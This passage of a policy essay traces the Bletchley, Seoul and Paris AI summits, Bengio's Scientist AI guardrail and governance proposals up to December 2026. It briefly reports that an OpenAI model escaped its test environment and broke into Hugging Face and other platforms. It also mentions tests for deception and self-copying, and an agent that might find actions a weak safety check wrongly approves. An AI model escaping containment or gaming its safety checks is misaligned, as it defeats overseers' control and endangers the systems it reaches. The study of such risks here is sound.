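| Global compute cap and MAGIC | Miotti and Wasil | No agreement |
| Proof of safety before training | Russell, Bengio, Miotti and Wasil | Developers responsible for safety, with no duty to prove it |
| Compulsory audits or licences | Future of Life Institute, Bengio | Voluntary testing |
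| International scientific body | Bengio | One report, with Bengio as chair |
| Another summit in six months | Future of Life Institute | Agreed, in South Korea |

Sunak's main announcement was that AI companies would give governments early access to their models for safety tests. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already promised Britain something like this in June, and Sunak did not explain what was new. He also did not say whether testers would get the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or could only send questions to the models. In his commentary for the Blavatnik School of Government, Martin noted that only a Western subset of the governments had joined the agreement, so it did not include China.

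The UK AI Safety Institute, which would carry out the tests, was a more solid result. However, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) records that Sunak had already announced it on 26 October. The institute grew out of an existing government taskforce. Its planned tests covered deception and models copying themselves, both of which matter for loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system.

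Control AI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* lists among its achievements that the communiqué did not endorse scaling policies. The declaration contains no such endorsement, but Control AI offers no evidence that its campaign was the reason. The summit also left the companies' voluntary policies in place and set no binding rules.

Before the summit, Miotti and Wasil published a scale for judging it. An "excellent" summit would agree on concrete limits to scaling and commit to ending the race to AGI. An "adequate" one would acknowledge the extinction risk and agree in principle to limit scaling and require proof of safety. An "insufficient" one would rely on voluntary measures and leave companies to govern themselves.

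On this scale the summit was insufficient. It did better than their description of failure in one respect, since governments as far apart as the United States and China agreed on some common principles. But the scale is harsh. An adequate summit would have needed every government there to accept limits on scaling, which was never likely at a meeting that Martin thought was "more a conference than a summit". The summit did better against the Future of Life Institute's list, because the hosts invited China, collected the companies' safety plans and arranged another meeting within six months. They did not agree to the compulsory audits or the working group on a global agency that were also on the list.

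The Wilton Hall speakers who commented afterwards were surprisingly positive. Leahy told Perrigo that Britain had "done something really phenomenal" and that summits were for laying the groundwork, while policy would come later. This is hard to reconcile with his demand that people say openly that AGI development should stop now, although delegates did discuss a pause in private.

Tegmark was pleased that the dispute between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms was "starting to melt away", as he put it in Bloomberg's *AI doomers take center stage at the UK's AI Summit*. He said that those who feared loss of control had realised they needed the other group as allies to get any safety standards at all.

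Trade unions and the AI researcher Gary Marcus were among those who signed a letter calling the summit a lost opportunity, dominated by big technology companies. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, complained of "complete industry capture", though she welcomed a late shift in the agenda towards nearer-term risks. Vidushi Marda, a delegate based in Bangalore, asked why most of the civil society groups at a supposedly global conversation were British or American.

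In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), the British computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall suggested that the governments agreed so easily because vague long-term dangers are better at uniting 27 countries than difficult problems they already have. She wanted the next summits to make room for harms affecting people today. Her explanation fits the declaration well, since acknowledging a possible catastrophe required nothing of the signatories. It fits the compute cap much less well, because the cap would have imposed heavy burdens immediately and no government took it up.

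The two camps agreed more on policy than on priorities. Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the Chatham House audience that the summit's focus was too narrow. She also said that she and Bengio would probably want many of the same outcomes. Both asked for regulators with the expertise and power to act, but the summit gave regulators no new powers.

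## Bengio's talk in May 2024 and the fate of the requests to 2026

Bengio gave his talk online on 21 May 2024, at noon in Britain and 20:00 in Seoul, where delegates to the second AI summit had just finished their first day. Wood moderated again. Tegmark and Tallinn returned to the panel, joined by Holly Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, and three journalists: Stijn Bronzwaer of the Dutch newspaper *NRC Handelsblad*, Will Henshall of *TIME* and Arjun Ramani of *The Economist*.

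The Existential Risk Observatory had also announced that Michelle Donelan, still Britain's technology secretary, would open the event, but she may not have done so. Two days later Wood, the moderator, thanked Bengio, all six panellists, the organisers and the audience, but not Donelan. He would probably have thanked her if she had joined live, though he might have left out a short recorded message.

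Wood published the audience's 88 questions, which are the best written evidence of what Bengio said. One viewer quoted him as saying that "the world is too complicated to have hard guarantees". Others mentioned his "Bayesian AI scientist" and AI that is "safe by design". One complained that he had gone too deeply into his research for an audience of journalists, policymakers and the general public, and another asked people to stop interrupting the only woman on the panel. The technical remarks match a plan Bengio had published in February. One question referred to a paper that he and 24 other experts had published in *Science* the day before the event.

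### The paper in *Science*

The 25 authors, who also included Russell and Hinton, thought AI might outperform people in many critical fields within the current decade or the next. According to *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, the University of Oxford's press release for the paper, they estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety. They also compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion.

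They wanted compulsory risk assessments and "safety cases", which are much the same as the affirmative evidence of safety that Miotti and Wasil had asked for. They also proposed that governments write strict rules in advance that would take effect automatically if AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. This is a good answer to people who object to regulating a danger that may never arrive. Governments would license the development of exceptionally capable systems and be ready to halt it.

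Russell complained in the press release that there were "more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies".

### An AI that predicts harm

Bengio's own research was about how to build an AI system that is safe from the start. He wanted a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and makes predictions but has no goals of its own. Other AI systems could propose actions, and the Scientist AI would estimate whether each might do serious harm.

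Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, starts from a weakness of ordinary training. Several theories often fit the same data equally well, but a neural network tends to settle on one of them and ignore the rest. If it has settled on the wrong one, it can be confidently wrong about something that matters for human survival. He therefore wants the AI to keep every plausible theory in view and weigh them by Bayes' rule:

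P(H | D) ∝ P(H) × P(D | H), where P(H) ∝ 2^(−L)

Here H is a theory, D is the data and L is the length of the theory in bits. A theory that takes ten more bits to write down than another starts out about a thousand times less probable. Theories that contradict the data are ruled out.

The AI then rejects an action if it can find any theory for which the probability that the theory is true and the action causes harm exceeds a set threshold. Suppose an automated system at a chemical plant wants to open a valve, and the threshold is 0.001:

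| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of a deadly leak if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve is sound | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| The pressure gauge reads low | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.00045 |
| The valve has corroded | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

A system that used only the most likely theory would calculate a risk of one in 10,000 and open the valve. Bengio's system would not open it, because the corrosion theory is over the threshold. The true theory should be among the plausible ones, so if none of them predicts serious harm, the true one doesn't either.

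If the AI assigned corrosion a probability of only 0.001, the product would be 0.0005 and the AI would allow the valve to open. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how unlikely a disaster must be, by the AI's estimate, before the AI may ignore it.

No computer can check every possible theory, so Bengio would train a neural network to estimate the probabilities. He worries most about "missing modes", which are plausible theories that the network omits. A network that wrongly assigns a high probability to the valve being dangerous will only be too cautious, but one that omits the possibility of corrosion will rate the valve safe and open it. Drawing more samples from the same network won't reveal the gap, because it rarely generates theories to which it assigns a low probability. Bengio suggests making it explore more widely and learn the theories in the scientific literature, so that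 it would miss only what people have missed too. That is an improvement, but a superintelligence might well propose actions whose dangers no human has considered.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio later derived upper limits on the probability of harm from an AI that is uncertain which theory is true. Like Russell, he treats the machine's uncertainty as a reason for caution, but he includes uncertainty about how the world works as well as about what people want.

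### The audience's doubts and Bengio's later answers

The viewer who had quoted Bengio on hard guarantees asked how humanity could survive superintelligence without them. Bengio has since given a partial answer through LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build the Scientist AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation, he accepted that neural networks will always make mistakes. His predictor would also estimate how reliable its answers were, and would reject a question when the estimate was low. This should catch many errors, though the estimate may be too high if the network has missed a theory.

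The interview also covers how LawZero would train the predictor to be honest. Today's language models learn what people tend to write, including their lies and mistakes. LawZero would label most training text as something somebody said, and label established facts, such as proved theorems, separately. If thousands of people write that the Earth is flat, the AI has to explain why they write it, and the best explanation is that they share a false belief. Users could then ask what is true instead of what a person would probably say. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal argument that such a predictor would be safe.

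Bengio told 80,000 Hours that nobody, including him, could guarantee that the companies' current methods would fail, but he would not accept "even a 1% chance" of something going terribly wrong. By that standard, he also has to show that the risk from his own design is below 1%, and a proof about an idealised predictor is not enough by itself to show that.

Another viewer asked why the design would escape the objections to "oracle" AIs, which only answer questions. One well-known objection is that anyone can turn an oracle into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal. Bengio now intends to do this himself, because businesses want agents. He would ask the predictor how likely an action is to meet both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose actions accordingly. He recognises that a clever agent might search for actions that a weaker safety check wrongly approves,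 and he hopes to prevent this by building the agent from the same predictor. This makes the plan more useful commercially, but less simple than a machine that never acts.

The hardest question was how to stop somebody else from building an unsafe superintelligence. A safe design reduces the risk only from developers who adopt it. Bengio had written in February that this political problem was separate from the scientific one, and LawZero cannot solve it through research. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) puts LawZero's funding from the Canadian and German governments at C$300 million. According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, a summary of the podcast interview, critics think that frontier AI is advancing so fast, and costs so much to match, that the Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

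One of the more popular questions was why the *Science* paper did not call for a global moratorium on AGI. The paper supported halting development in response to worrying capabilities, which is a narrower request. Bengio has since moved closer to the questioner's position. He has signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence, and in September 2026 he told the United Nations Security Council that nobody should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* says that developers should have to convince independent experts that a system is safe before they train it.

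### Seoul and Paris

Miotti and Wasil had wanted governments to receive a draft treaty at the second summit, in Seoul. The summit instead produced two much weaker documents. Sixteen technology companies made voluntary safety commitments, and 27 states and the European Union signed a declaration in favour of "collaborative international approaches". Mark Brakel, who had been on the Wilton Hall programme, responded that "goodwill alone is not sufficient", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit*. Tegmark, who attended, accused the big technology companies of distracting attention from existential risk and compared their lobbying to the tobacco industry's.

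Bengio delivered the interim version of the scientific report that the Bletchley summit had asked him to chair. More than 70 experts contributed. *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) contains no policy recommendations, as governments had requested. Bengio had therefore spent the week as both the neutral chair of an official review and an advocate of licensing and compulsory safety cases.

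On the day of his talk, EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act. The Act did more to advance the requests from Bletchley than anything delegates signed in Seoul.

France held the next summit in Paris in February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had "excised" discussion of risk. Companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and the opening speaker told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. JD Vance, the US vice president, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement.

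The Observatory organised a debate at the National Conservatory of Arts and Crafts in Paris to fill the gap. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI Safety Debate with prof. Yoshua Bengio* lists Bengio as keynote speaker and a panel of Tallinn, Billy Perrigo of *TIME*, Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist* and Emma Verhoeff of the Dutch foreign ministry. Barten was to host and Wood to moderate. The page shows 48 people registered, compared with the 300 places Barten had offered at Wilton Hall.

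### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

By then Barten had made his own proposal, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. He outlined it in *TIME* in November 2024 and published a full paper on it with Rebecca Scholefield and Samuel Martin in March 2025. *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, which Barten posted as Otto (2025), summarised how the treaty would work.

AI safety institutes like Britain's would set a compute threshold, and developers could train models above it only under regular audits. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, including loss of control, the states in the treaty would have to make sure its development stopped. Unlike Miotti and Wasil, the three authors would not exempt an international laboratory.

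States would enforce the treaty themselves. They could track chip sales, look for large data centres and their energy use, and send inspectors. In *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), an episode of the London Futurists podcast, Barten said governments should concentrate on the chip supply chain because it depends on a few specialised companies. His hosts were less confident, pointing out that nuclear weapons had spread despite treaties and that advanced AI gets cheaper every year.

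Barten took the idea of a conditional pause from the companies' responsible scaling policies. He wanted to keep the condition but take the decision to pause away from developers, who have a financial stake in the result and spend most of their time making models more capable. He thought even sceptics could sign, since a country that doesn't think AI will ever become dangerous should not expect to have to pause.

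This is clever, but he overstates it when he says sceptics have no rational reason to refuse. They would have to accept audits and inspections immediately, and they might fear that foreign institutes would stop a harmless project. The institutes might also disagree about the evidence. If American testers found a Chinese model dangerous and Chinese testers did not, the treaty would face its worst crisis when states most needed it.

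The main objection is that the United States and China would both have to join. A commenter on Barten's post compared this to climate negotiations, where the largest polluters resist giving up their advantages. Barten admitted on the podcast that relations between the two countries were poor, but expected more capable AI to frighten governments into cooperating.

### The requests in December 2026

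In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and several other platforms. Other disclosures followed. The incidents showed that a leading company could lose control of an agent, though not that AI could cause extinction. They brought many of the requests from 2023 back into politics.

| Request from 2023 | Position in December 2026 | Status |
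|---|---|---|
| Stop AGI development | One company has delayed training its next model | Voluntary |
| Global compute cap and a single laboratory | OpenAI has suggested limits on capability instead | Proposed |
| Proof of safety before training | Bengio has repeated the request at the UN | Proposed |
| Compulsory audits | The EU can evaluate models; US companies have promised audits | Binding in the EU, voluntary in the US |
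| Licences for frontier AI | Bengio has repeated the request at the UN | Proposed |
| International scientific body | Bengio has chaired an international report | Advisory |
| AI treaty | Britain wants an international compact | Proposed |

The EU has gone furthest. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). These powers come close to the audits that the Future of Life Institute wanted, although developers still don't need a licence to start training. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over escaped agents as early as that month.

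American companies have mostly made promises. On 29 September, President Trump and six of them signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. Until it does, companies can't be legally held to the accord, which was also the weakness of the responsible scaling policies of 2023.

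Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who treated a moratorium as the most extreme option in 2023, now wants to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

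Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei described as "very substantial" (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). But in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

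In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already objected in September to letting the industry regulate itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. This is a strong argument against relying on voluntary delays, but a weaker one against Amodei's proposed law, which would let governments overrule him.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made their own proposal on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggest measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as in a choice among eight equally likely words, so a lower score is better.

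This score measures what a model can do rather than the compute that goes into it, so better algorithms would not make a limit on the score obsolete as they would a compute cap. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the score misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Miotti and Wasil had given a number for their limit, but Constantin notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

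Also on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham's language goes further than Sunak's did at Bletchley, but he has not yet secured an agreement.

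In October, more than 400 scientists, including Bengio and Hinton, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems and record every failure (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had recently suggested an international "technology stability board" with similar duties.

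Bengio doubts that governments will act in time. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter of 8 October, he rejected the argument that each company or country must win the race because its rivals would be worse, and invited safety-minded staff to join efforts like LawZero. He admitted that people inside the companies have information and resources that outsiders lack. If the most cautious employees leave, fewer people will also be there to object to a reckless decision. Bengio answered that their presence had not slowed the race enough, because safety work can conflict with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model.
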